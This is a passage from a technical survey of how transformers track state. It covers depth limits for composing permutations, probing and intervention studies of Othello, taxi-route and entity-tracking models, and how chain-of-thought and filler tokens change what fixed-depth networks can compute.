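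Increasing the width helped far less than adding layers, as the theory predicts. With six layers, each doubling of the width let the model handle sequences only about seven permutations longer. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need vectors with about $2^{49}$ entries to match the 24-layer model.

These experiments support the claim that the required depth grows logarithmically with sequence length, but they don't establish how long a sequence a given depth can handle. For eight layers, Merrill and Sabharwal's line gives about 31 permutations, while He and colleagues measured 110 with vectors of the same size. The accuracy thresholds differ slightly and the training differs a lot. Liu and colleagues got more than 99 percent accuracy on $A_5$ and $S_5$ at length 100 with at most 16 layers, but that was the best of 20 runs, and their training was unstable. By contrast, in *Pretraining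 Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, a transformer with eight times the usual training still performed at chance beyond eight permutations.

### How much data a longer sequence takes

Ebrahimi and colleagues asked how many training examples a model needs to track state when the test sequences come from the same source as the training sequences. Their main task was adding numbers modulo $m$, where $m$ is the number of possible states. They varied $m$ from 2 to 100 and the maximum sequence length from 5 to 30. For each combination, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs learned the task almost perfectly. The search took more than 200,000 training runs.

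The table shows some of the results for a six-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network. Both received the correct running sum as the target at every position.

| Examples needed | Length 5 | Length 10 | Length 20 | Length 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo 2, mixed lengths up to the maximum: transformer | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| Modulo 2, mixed lengths up to the maximum: LSTM | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
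| Modulo 5, one fixed length: transformer | 528 | 3,900 | 9,200 | 20,800 |
| Modulo 5, one fixed length: LSTM | 95 | 70 | 39 | 31 |

Longer sequences contain more running sums, so each one should teach a model more. The LSTM benefits from this and the transformer doesn't.

The number of states matters as much as the length. For sequences of exactly ten numbers, the transformer needed 121 examples to learn addition modulo 2, 21,900 for modulo 20, a million for modulo 50 and 15.2 million for modulo 75. It did not learn addition modulo 100 with any amount of data tried, whereas the LSTM learned it with 16,600 examples.

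The transformer barely learned anything when the only target was the final sum. It needed 364 examples to learn to add ten bits modulo 2, more than a third of the 1,024 possible sequences, and it failed completely at length 20. The LSTM learned the task at length 30 from 309 examples.

Training the transformers on sequences of one length did little to help them at another, both for permutations of five objects and for addition modulo 5. Models with this weakness also failed on sequences longer than those in training. At twice the maximum training length, the transformers were close to chance in every format, even for addition modulo 2, while recurrent networks trained on running sums usually remained perfect. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) shows the same contrast with eight layers. At 256 seat swaps, eight times the training length, an ordinary transformer gave the correct arrangement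 0.85 percent of the time, about as often as random guessing among the 120 possible arrangements. Adding a recurrent connection raised this to 97.3 percent.

### Expressible is not the same as learned

A function is expressible if some setting of the weights computes it, and learnable if training finds such a setting. Mozer and colleagues emphasize that the theorems about logarithmic depth concern only expressibility. For example, adding bits modulo 2 is expressible in a few layers at every length, but the transformers failed at it on sequences longer than those they were trained on.

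One likely obstacle is that an ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer, so it has to learn the same merging operation again for every round of the tree method. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) tested a network with the tree built in. The network reuses one learned merging operation and adds rounds as the input grows. After training on sequences of 4 to 18 permutations of five objects, it made few errors on much longer sequences, in tests that went up to 180 permutations. A standard transformer with the same training did not generalize this way. The fixed-depth bound doesn't apply to a network that adds rounds, but the result shows that training can find a merging operation that works far beyond the training lengths.

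Another obstacle is that training data rarely show the state. Nearly all the successes above depended on training with the correct state as a target at every position. When He and colleagues gave only the final answer, their models did no better than guessing on all four groups, including the rotations of a dial at length 8. Liu and colleagues hid a random share of the states in $S_5$ sequences of length 100 and found that transformers could fail when few states remained visible, while an LSTM still learned the task.

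This weakens the inference from "a hundred layers are enough" to "models with a hundred layers track state". A novel doesn't list where every character is after each sentence, so a model trained on it would have to learn tracking from sparse hints. Large language models may manage this where the networks in these experiments can't, because they have far more data and parameters, but that is a claim about training, and the number of layers is not evidence for it.

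### Rules that stop at a certain length

A model doesn't need to generalize to longer sequences if its training data include every length it will encounter. Ebrahimi and colleagues accept this in principle, but their results show that it could require a lot of training data, since the number of examples a transformer needs multiplies with both sequence length and the number of states.

The depth limit also affects what we can infer from correct answers. A trade changes a seating in the same way whether it is the ninth or the nine-hundredth, so one rule covers stories of any length. If a model is right about stories with up to 30 trades but does no better than chance at 60, it may have learned that rule and have too few layers to keep applying it, or it may have learned separate solutions for the lengths it was trained on.

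These explanations lead to different predictions. If depth is the limit, models should break down at about the same point whatever the training length, and deeper models should break down later. He and colleagues found this pattern on $A_5$, where the two-layer models lost track after about eight updates however long their training sequences were. If the solutions are specific to certain lengths, models should break down soon after the longest training sequence, even on tasks that need little depth. Ebrahimi and colleagues found this for addition.

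In both cases, the model may well compute the true state of every story within its range, so it would be wrong to say that it doesn't track state there. But a world model should include a general rule for what a trade does, one that applies to any story, and a model is about equally likely to succeed within the range of training with or without such a rule. Tests on stories longer than those in training are better evidence, if the model has enough layers for them. Such tests are hard to design for commercial language models because outsiders rarely know how long the comparable stories in the training data were.

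## What trained transformers compute when they track state

Test accuracy often can't show whether a model has one rule for a trade or separate solutions for different lengths, so researchers also look inside the network. Small transformers trained on permutations learn versions of the tree method. Pretrained language models seem to handle simple stories differently, recording which things belong together as they process the story but working out the effect of later changes only when a question arrives.

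### What a successful probe shows

To probe a network for the seating, a researcher runs it on many stories, records the vector at one layer and position each time, and trains a classifier, the probe, to predict from that vector who sits in seat 3. The network stays unchanged. If the probe does well on new stories, the vector contains the information in a form that this kind of classifier can extract, at least for stories like those in the test.

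However, a powerful probe could score well even if the activations merely copy the story's text, because the text determines the seating and the probe could work it out. Researchers guard against this by using simple probes, often linear ones, which only compute weighted sums, and by training the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

And since a network may not use what a probe finds, researchers combine probes with interventions that change the activations.

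### Two mechanisms for composing permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas used both methods to find out how transformers compose permutations. Their main model was Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model pretrained on general text. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations, for three objects and for five, and trained the model on 90 percent of them to give the arrangement after every step. They also trained other sizes of Pythia and several GPT-2 models, some pretrained and some from scratch.

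Researchers first worked out what four candidate methods for tracking permutations would look like inside a network. A network could compose the permutations in order, one per layer. It could use a constant-depth method, which exists for three objects but, if TC0 and NC1 differ, not for five. It could compose the permutations in a tree. Or it could compute the parity of the result (whether it is an odd or even permutation) in a few layers and use a tree for the rest.

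To distinguish these, they took pairs of sequences that differ only in the first permutation. They ran the network on one sequence and, at a single layer, replaced the activations at the first few positions with those from the other sequence. If the network then gives the other sequence's answer, the replaced positions contained everything it still needed about the first permutation.

Suppose there are eight permutations. In the tree method, the first one affects the final answer through position 2 after one layer, position 4 after two and position 8 after three. The stretch that has to be overwritten therefore doubles with each layer.

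| Method | Positions to overwrite after 0, 1, 2 and 3 layers | What a probe should be able to read |
|---|---|---|
| One permutation per layer | 1, 2, 3, 4 | The arrangement at one more position per layer |
| Constant depth | 1 until the method finishes, then all 8 | The arrangement at every position from some fixed layer on |
| Tree | 1, 2, 4, 8 | The arrangement at twice as many positions per layer |
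| Parity, then tree | As with constant depth for parity, as with the tree for the rest | Parity at every position from an early layer on, the arrangement as with the tree |

The trained models consistently matched either the tree or the parity-first pattern, and probing and overwriting always indicated the same one. Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign of step-by-step composition, or of the constant-depth method even for three objects, where it would work at every length. They caution that matching a pattern doesn't prove that a network implements exactly the corresponding method.

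One way to distinguish the two mechanisms is with linear probes. A probe can read the parity from an early layer in parity-first models, but only from the last layer, or not at all, in tree models. With three objects, a probe on the early layers of a parity-first model gave the correct arrangement a probability of about one third. This is the probability expected from parity alone, because three of the six possible arrangements have each parity.

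The overwriting experiments are consistent with this. Both kinds of model show the doubling pattern when the two sequences lead to results of the same parity, but only the tree models show it when the parities differ, because the parity-first models have already computed parity for the whole sequence in their early layers.

Parity-first models also have attention heads that attend mainly to odd permutations, which a network has to count to find the parity. In a parity-first model trained on five objects, the clearest such head attended significantly more to odd permutations at 83.6 percent of the sequence lengths tested. In a tree model, the highest figure for any head was 5.9 percent.

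Which mechanism a model learns depends partly on chance, since changing the order of the training data can change it. Model size makes little difference, but architecture and starting weights matter. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two mechanisms. Pythia models tended to learn the tree if they were pretrained and the parity-first method if they were not.

Li, Guo and Andreas could also influence which method models learned in the three-object task. Models first trained to predict parity then learned the parity-first method, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the tree method. Models trained from scratch on artificial documents, in which some permutations were more common in some topics than others, always learned the tree method. Training on documents made of random permutations had no such effect.

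Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the training length and then failed abruptly, but tree models usually got further. In one experiment, five GPT-2 models were trained on gradually longer sequences. After training on sequences of 25 permutations, all five were perfect at that length. Only the two that learned the tree could also handle 50. The other three had learned the parity-first method.

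As sequences got longer, parity-first models typically began to get the arrangement wrong while still getting the parity right. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a shallow circuit tracking five objects can also do no better than getting the parity right on long random sequences.

These models track state in the sense that they give right answers, and a probe can find the arrangement in their activations. But they don't compute each arrangement from the previous one, even though they were trained to output the arrangement after every permutation.

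The sequences contained only permutations, and Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use the same mechanisms to track situations that a text describes.

### The board in Othello

Experiments with the board game Othello provided early evidence that a network can learn to represent a state that never appears in its training data. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, with no information about the board or the rules.

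On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time. Memorizing games can't explain this, because a network trained without any of the games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of 0.02 percent on the full range of games.

Linear probes did poorly at classifying a square as black, white or empty. Their error rate was at least 20.4 percent, compared with 26.7 percent for the best linear probe of an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reached 1.7 percent on the trained network but no lower than 25.4 percent on an untrained one, so the low error rate reflects something the network learned, not just the probe's extra power.

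Li, Hopkins and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite color. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Measured against the legal moves on that board, they averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The intervention worked just as well for boards that can't arise in any legal game.

Neel Nanda and colleagues later found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that linear probes do work if the discs are labeled by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, instead of by color. Since the players alternate, the same disc switches label after every move. The activations encoded the board all along, but relative to the player to move, which is a good reason not to conclude much from a failed probe.

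*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites later evidence that the network's model of the board is fragmented. The network seems to compute the board by applying many independent rules, each for a small part of it, although it may also have learned a single compact method.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues found that medium-sized probes read an Othello square less accurately when it had just changed or had stayed the same for a long time. This suggests that the network doesn't update a square at once and then simply keep it. The Othello results are strong evidence for a readable state that affects predictions, but weak evidence that the network updates this state move by move.

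The Othello results have little bearing on the circuit bound, because an Othello game has at most 60 moves and the bound rules out nothing when input length is capped. The bound would become relevant in a game that can go on forever, such as chess without its rules for draws. The Othello network's success is therefore consistent with the bound, which gives no reason to doubt that the network represents the board.

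### Valid turns on an incoherent map

A network can pass the usual tests for world state and still behave as if it had no consistent representation of the world. The clearest examples are the transformers that Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained on taxi routes in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "east". One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third from random walks.

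| Test | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is a valid turn | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Same continuations accepted after two routes to the same state | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Share of the continuations that should tell two states apart that do so | 20% | 24% | 100% |

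The test's design may partly explain the first two networks' low scores. A continuation counted as accepted only if the network gave each of its turns a probability of more than 1 percent, and a network that predicts shortest routes well should give very little probability to a valid but pointless turn. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* also criticizes this kind of test for depending on a sensitive threshold. But this explanation doesn't apply to the third network, which was trained on valid turns of every kind and still treated two routes to the same place differently half the time.

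Vafa, Chen and colleagues also reconstructed a map from each network's routes. Their procedure used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when real streets could not account for a route. The map for the network trained on random walks had streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. Correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate gave a map much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random.

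The defects matter in practice. The network trained on shortest routes reached the destination by valid turns 99 percent of the time, but only 8 percent of the time when random valid turns replaced 10 percent of its choices. The network trained on random walks still reached the destination 97 percent of the time when half of its choices were replaced.

A probe of these networks could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time, so they clearly have a readable state. But they don't consistently base their predictions on it. The fixed-depth bound can't be the cause, because every route had fewer than 100 turns.

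The same tests gave different results for two Othello networks that had looked similar. The network trained on random games scored at least 98 percent on every test, while the one trained on championship games almost never treated two openings alike when they led to the same board. Random games, like random walks, contain many ways of reaching the same state and many ways of continuing from it.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a pretrained network relies on when it learns a new task. They randomly labeled each state of a world 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few labeled sequences, and looked at its predictions for others. If the network relies on the true state, it should predict the same label for sequences that end in the same state. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a transformer pretrained on Othello scored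 0.70, about the same as one without pretraining.

The networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves, and predicting the next legal move doesn't require more than that. When Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained them to output the whole board, the networks often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

In a more extreme case from physics, a transformer trained on ten million simulated solar systems predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. But when it was then trained to predict gravitational forces, its output fitted a different and meaningless law of gravity in each of five samples.

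These experiments show which features a network most easily uses to learn new tasks, which is not quite the same as what it computes. A network could represent the full board in its activations and still learn new tasks from the legal moves. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against a world model that the network can apply to new tasks than against a board state that can be read from its activations.

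### Updating at the event or assembling at the question

The Othello network needs the board state at every position, because the legal moves always depend on it. But in a story, many sentences can pass before a word depends on where something is. A network could update the state after each event, or keep the events separate and combine them only when a question requires it. Tang and colleagues found the second pattern in stories about boxes, and two other studies show in more detail how it can work.

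In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question about what one of them believes a container holds. They found that their main model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, labels each character, container and drink as first or second by order of appearance. At the word for each drink, the model stores the labels of its character and container. When the question names a character and a container, the model uses their labels to find the label of the right drink, then uses that label to retrieve the drink itself.

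An intervention by Prakash and colleagues distinguishes the label for a drink from the drink itself. In one story the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. In another the right answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. They copied the activations at the last position before the answer from the second story into the first. When they copied them after layer 56, the answer became "tea". When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, it became "beer", which is wrong for both stories. In those layers the activations contained something like "the first drink", which the network then looked up in the story it was given.

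Prakash and colleagues suggest that such labels are useful because the question is still unknown while the network processes the story. Labeling everything lets the network answer many possible questions later without working out the answers in advance. So the network organizes information as it processes the story, but each container is filled only once in these stories, so the network never has to replace an old state.

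Oh and Demberg (2026) added such a change in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. In their stories, box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy, then the items in R and S trade places. If the network stored the new state at that point, the information that R now holds the sock should pass through the sentence about the swap. Instead, the information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the answer. The swap sentence affected only which box's original contents the network retrieved. To answer a question about box R, the network used the label of box S and retrieved the item the story had first placed there.

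Oh and Demberg found this in four models from the Gemma and Llama families, though the details differed. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89 percent accuracy with the others disabled. With random sets of 38 heads, accuracy was 34 percent, about the same as guessing among three objects.

This method handles a single swap well but fails on some other changes. Tang and colleagues found that when a story says to remove an object from a box, CodeLlama marks the object as removed regardless of which box it was in. This never causes an error in the standard version of the test, because each object exists only once, so they wrote stories in which it should. In one kind, the hat is in box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from box 0. When asked what box 3 contains, CodeLlama left out the hat in 84 percent of cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49 percent.

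In another kind of example, the text describes an object being removed from one box and later put into another. CodeLlama left the object out 62 percent of the time, but Llama-3.1-70B did so only 1 percent of the time. Erasing the mark from CodeLlama's activations corrected 66 percent of its errors about the hat, but only 24 percent of its errors about objects that had been put back, because getting those right also requires knowing the order of events.

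These models thus track state in the sense that they often answer correctly, and part of the state becomes readable after the question appears. There is no good evidence so far that they maintain a complete state or update it after each event.

Tang and colleagues suspect that their models behave differently from the permutation models of Li, Guo and Andreas because the stories name the objects that move. A network can then find the answer by looking up names, with little need to compose updates. In the story of Ana and the others, each trade is described only by the seats involved, so looking up names isn't enough.

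It is also unclear how far the method extends. Oh and Demberg's main experiments use one swap, and their extra tests add only a second, irrelevant one. A network that follows a chain of swaps only after the question has to do so in the layers that remain. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the answer to a story without any swaps is ready only at about layer 56. If each relevant swap required another lookup spanning several layers, a single pass could follow only a handful of swaps. For a longer chain, the network would have to merge swaps in parallel, as the permutation models do, and none of these studies found a pretrained language model doing that.

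## Writing the state down in reasoning tokens

A network that can apply only a few seat swaps in one forward pass can still track the seating through a long story if it writes down the new seating after each swap. Each token it writes becomes input for the next pass, so no single pass has to apply more than one swap.

### One trade per pass

Suppose the model's vocabulary has one token for each of the 120 seatings, so that CBADE means Chloe, Ben, Ana, Dev and Eli are in seats 1 to 5, in that order. The model then takes four passes to track the original story of four trades.

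| Pass | Last seating in the text | Next trade in the story | Seating the pass writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCDE | 1 and 3 | CBADE |
| 2 | CBADE | 3 and 5 | CBEDA |
| 3 | CBEDA | 2 and 3 | CEBDA |
| 4 | CEBDA | 3 and 4 | CEDBA |

Each pass has to find the next trade and look up its effect on the last seating, in a table covering 120 seatings and 10 possible trades. A longer story requires more passes, but not deeper ones. Real models have no tokens for whole seatings, so they write out the five names instead, and each name is another lookup.

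Within a single pass, lower layers cannot use what higher layers computed at earlier positions. Writing the seating down gets around this, because the top layer's output at one position becomes the bottom layer's input at the next. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero.

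They also checked that models benefit from reading their results back, not just from the extra training signal. Some of their models had to predict every running product of a sequence of permutations of five objects but never received those products as input. Others wrote the products down and received them as input. Only the models with a written chain learned the task well, even with very few layers. Accuracy without a chain mostly stayed near 20 percent, the rate expected from guessing one of five numbers.

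Finding the right trade is the less obvious part of each pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, construct a transformer that does it by counting. When trade $k$ is next, one attention head spreads its attention evenly over a start marker and the $k-1$ seatings before the latest one. The marker contributes 1 and the seatings contribute 0, so the average is $1/k$. The same trick gives $1/j$ at the position of the $j$-th trade in the story. A normalization step then turns each number $x$ into the vector

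$$\phi(x) = \frac{(x,\,1,\,-x,\,-1)}{\sqrt{2x^2+2}}.$$

All these vectors have length 1, so the dot product of $\phi(1/k)$ and $\phi(1/j)$ is 1 when $j = k$ and smaller otherwise. A second head that attends only to the best match therefore finds trade $k$.

The proof assumes that this head picks the best match no matter how narrow the margin. For trades 1,000 and 1,001, the dot product falls short of 1 by only about $5 \times 10^{-13}$, a difference that 32-bit numbers can't represent. Numbered events avoid this problem, because the model can write the number next to each seating and search for the one that follows.

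### How many written steps are enough

The length of the chain has to grow with the story. A constant number of passes is still a constant-depth circuit, and a number proportional to $\log n$ doesn't help either. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a machine with memory proportional to $\log n$ can simulate chains of logarithmic length. Li and colleagues tightened this to TC0, as did Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*

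A fixed-depth transformer that writes only logarithmically many tokens stays in TC0 because a circuit can check every possible chain of tokens at once. With two possible tokens and $3\log_2 n$ written steps, there are only $n^3$ chains. For each chain, the circuit checks in parallel whether every token is the one the model would have written after the tokens before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it. With $n$ written steps there would be $2^n$ chains, too many for a circuit of polynomial size.

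A linear number of steps is enough for every regular language, because the model can write one state of the automaton per token. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a construction in which each token is the output of one gate in a Boolean circuit, and the position encoding specifies the next gate and where its inputs are. A chain of $T$ tokens can therefore evaluate any circuit with $T$ gates, however deep it is. This construction needs different weights for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses one set of weights for all lengths, but it relies on idealized attention and a slightly generalized normalization step. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarizes results showing that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the chain's length is unlimited.

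| Written steps | What a fixed-depth transformer can compute | Five seats at every length? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | only problems in TC0 | not if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | only problems in TC0 | not if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Proportional to $n$ | all regular languages, and some problems beyond them | yes |
| Polynomial in $n$ | exactly the problems in P | yes |
| Unlimited | anything a Turing machine can compute | yes |

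The shortest chain that works for the five seats lies somewhere between the second and third rows. A pass can merge several permutations before it writes. A lookup table for a block of $\log_2 n$ permutations has $120^{\log_2 n} \approx n^{6.9}$ rows, so $n/\log_2 n$ written steps are enough if the network's width can grow polynomially in $n$. Further layers can merge several blocks and shorten the chain by another factor of $\log n$. He and colleagues conjecture that a model needs on the order of $n/\log n$ steps for accuracy close to 1 on long random words in $A_5$. Because polynomial width allows a shorter chain than this, the conjecture can hold only for networks whose width grows more slowly.

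### Filler tokens add width, not depth

The extra passes help only if each one depends on what the previous one wrote. Suppose the model has to produce a thousand dots before it answers. The dots are known in advance, so a single forward pass can process the question and all the dots together. The dots add a thousand columns to the grid but no rows. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman point out in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that a polynomial number of dots turns an input of length $n$ into one of polynomial length. A circuit whose size is polynomial in that new length is also polynomial in $n$, so the computation stays in TC0.

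Extra columns can still help with problems that split into many independent parts. Pfau and colleagues showed this with 3SUM, a problem in which the model receives a list of short digit strings and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, modulo 10. Each dot can add up one pair, and the next layer can then check for a third string that completes the sum. With lists of twelve three-digit strings, a four-layer transformer got 66 percent right without dots, close to chance, and 100 percent with them.

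Models don't easily learn to use dots this way. A transformer trained only on examples with dots did no better than one without dots. Training succeeded when half the examples had the sums of all the pairs, in a fixed order, in place of the dots. Chains in which later steps depended on the results of earlier ones didn't help, because a model can't use dots to carry out such steps.

Early tests found no benefit from filler tokens in commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found modest gains in newer ones. On problems that require recalling two facts and adding them, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1 to 24.1 percent, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3 to 35.6 percent. Filler before the question didn't help, which is consistent with models using the filler positions for computation, since positions before the question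 have no access to it.

### Erasing the chain

If a model exceeds the limits of a single pass because it writes out a chain of reasoning, removing the chain should bring those limits back. He et al. prove three theorems to this effect, all of which follow from the fact that a constant number of passes is still a shallow computation. The theorems hold for any transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision, however it was trained.

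The necessity theorem applies when someone replaces a finished chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as dots or a repetition of the question. The model then answers in one pass from text that a shallow computation could have produced, so its accuracy is at most the task's ceiling.

The depth theorem shows that no shallow computation can imitate the chain of a successful model. Let $\eta$ be the average distance between the model's distribution of chains and an imitator's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Swapping in the imitator's chains changes accuracy by at most $\eta$, and afterwards accuracy is at most the ceiling, so

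$$\text{accuracy} - \text{ceiling} \le \eta.$$

For a model that gets 90 percent of long random words in $A_5$ right, $\eta$ must be at least about 0.88.

According to the locality theorem, some shallow computation can extract the answer from the question and the finished chain at least as reliably as the model does, because the model's final pass that produces the answer is also shallow.

Small transformers behaved as the necessity theorem predicts. Those that learned to write the running product after each element of $A_5$ scored 1.000 accuracy at every length up to 128. When He and colleagues replaced these chains with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, close to the 1/60 (0.0167) expected from guessing. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, models scored 0.709 to 0.804 at length 32 with their chains and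 0.014 to 0.019 without them.

A drop like this doesn't by itself show that the task needed a chain. Models trained to write chains also fell to chance accuracy without them on the dial rotations and the light switch, although other small transformers trained without chains solved both tasks in one pass. A model that has learned to take its answer from the chain can't do so once the chain is removed. Retraining can produce a model that handles dials and light switches without a chain, but if TC0 and NC1 differ, no training can do that for long sequences from $A_5$.

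In another experiment, the chain recorded running products only at intervals of two, four, eight and so on. Every model with a chain shorter than the input stayed at chance. Training on these shorter chains evidently failed to find a solution that exists, so the bound doesn't explain the result. Recording every second product requires combining the last product with two new elements, which takes a table with $60^3 = 216{,}000$ entries. Models of the same depth learned to follow about 30 elements in one pass when training gave them the correct product at every position.

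He and colleagues also put the $A_5$ problem into words for four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. An object starts in one of 60 named orientations, and the prompt lists the rotations to apply and what each one does. Using chain of thought, Qwen3-32B named the final orientation correctly in 62 percent of problems with four rotations and 29 percent with eight. When filler replaced the chain of thought, or the model had to answer at once, no model exceeded 3 percent for any number of rotations tested.

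The decline from 62 to 29 percent probably has little to do with circuit complexity. The experiment cut chains off at 2,048 tokens, and on the commutative dial problem the same model fell even faster, from 60 to 14 percent. Erasing the chain also hurt performance about as much on the solvable groups as on $A_5$. He and colleagues had expected almost no effect there, and they report that they were wrong. The models worked through every problem step by step, even when a shortcut existed.

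On mathematics problems, the same intervention of erasing the chains lowered the accuracy of four open-weight reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points on the benchmark MATH-500. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 edition of AIME, a competition for American high school students, and 69 points on the 2025 edition. No one knows the highest accuracy that shallow computation could reach on these benchmarks, so it isn't clear how much of the loss comes from that limit and how much from the models' tendency to rely on their chains.

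Shuffling the sentences of a chain lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain. This fits the locality theorem, since after a sentence shuffle the model only needs to find the sentence that gives the answer. Truncation showed a similar pattern. When Qwen3-32B kept the first half of its chain on the 2024 AIME problems, it got 33 percent right, and that half already contained the answer for 38 percent of them.

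### A thousand room swaps

Some current models can follow very long sequences of swaps when they can write out reasoning tokens. Jeonghoon Lee of the company Attractor Dynamics tested ten models in November 2026 for *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*. Each document put five people in five rooms and listed up to 1,000 numbered swaps, and the models had to give everyone's final room. They were told not to run code. The results with 1,000 swaps were as follows.

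| Documents fully right, of five | Models |
|---|---|
| 5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 4 | GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 |
| 1 | Grok 4.7 |
| 0 | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3-Ultra |

Five documents are too few to rank the models. In one of the five, everyone ended up in their starting room, so answering "nobody moved" every time would have scored one out of five. But three perfect scores on sequences this long are hard to explain by luck.

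The number of reasoning tokens grew with the length of the story, as the theorems require. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used a median of 3,092 tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 per swap. GPT-6.2 Sol used about 11 per swap for 1,000 swaps.

The circuit bound no longer applies when the chain can grow with the input, so the failures have other causes. Nemotron-3-Ultra reached its limit of 32,768 output tokens on every document without giving an answer, and Qwen3.5-397B repeated the starting rooms. Small error rates also add up over many steps. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.999 completes 1,000 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time, and later swaps don't correct a mistake.

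Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model in the same study, had to give the combined effect of two permutations. Without visible reasoning, it was right in 3 of 100 cases and usually repeated the second permutation. With written steps, it was right in 96 of 100. It also made no errors with written steps on sequences of 8, 16 or 32 permutations, but it got 6 of 8 right at length 128 and 1 of 4 at length 256. Two permutations are far too few for the depth bound to matter, so the failure without writing must come from what the model learned.

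Lee also tried moving the composition out of the model. The model read the document 50 lines at a time and listed which two people swapped in each line, and an ordinary program multiplied the permutations using a table. All seven models that Lee tested both ways at 1,000 swaps solved all five documents with this method, including the four that had solved none alone. Those four evidently read individual swaps correctly and fail only at keeping track of them. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, which solved every document either way, the median time per document fell from 136 to 10 seconds. Documents in such a rigid format don't require a language model, though, since a simple text-matching rule combined with the same program solved them all in less than a millisecond each.

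### Learning to write useful steps

The theorems about chains show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Developers often train reasoning models with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final answer regardless of the steps before it. In January 2026, Ran-Milo and colleagues worked out when this training produces step-by-step chains in one-layer transformers with a simplified form of attention.

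In Ran-Milo and colleagues' task, the input lists the links of two separate chains of points in any order, followed by a starting point, and the model must name the last point of the chain that contains it. The model may write other points before answering. It could earn the full reward by moving back and forth until it reaches the end, but they prove that training leads it to go straight there, one point per token. This happens only if enough training problems start close to the end. The model then also solves problems that need more steps than any in training. If such easy problems are too rare, the model's behavior hardly changes even after exponentially long training. This is probably because an untrained model rarely stays on the right chain for long, so on problems that need many steps, the reward gives almost no information about which steps were good.

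Abbe and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result. Their task is to decide whether three marked points in a network of links lie on one large loop or three separate ones. In the version they use to explain the difficulty, looking at fewer than $n$ links gives no hint of the answer, where $n$ is the length of the shorter loops. They show that a transformer with random initial weights, trained by gradient descent on the final answer alone, doesn't get noticeably better than chance, even if it can write a polynomial number of tokens. Performance does improve when the transformer is trained on useful intermediate steps.

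The two results are compatible because Ran-Milo and colleagues' task includes easy problems, whose answers depend on only a few links, while the loop task has none. Large language models start reinforcement learning in a better position than either kind of network because their pretraining text contains many worked solutions.

### Whether a written state is internal

A model that writes down each seating clearly tracks the seating in some sense, but it is less clear whether this supports the claim that language models track world state *internally*.

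One reason to say that the model doesn't track the state internally is that only the text has to survive from one step to the next. If someone deleted all the activations a transformer had computed so far and kept the tokens, one pass over those tokens would rebuild the activations, and the model would continue as before. In a story about people trading seats, the seating after trade 500 is available to the pass that applies trade 501 because it is written in the text. When a person follows the same story with pencil and paper, we usually say that the notes hold the seating and that the person knows how to update them.

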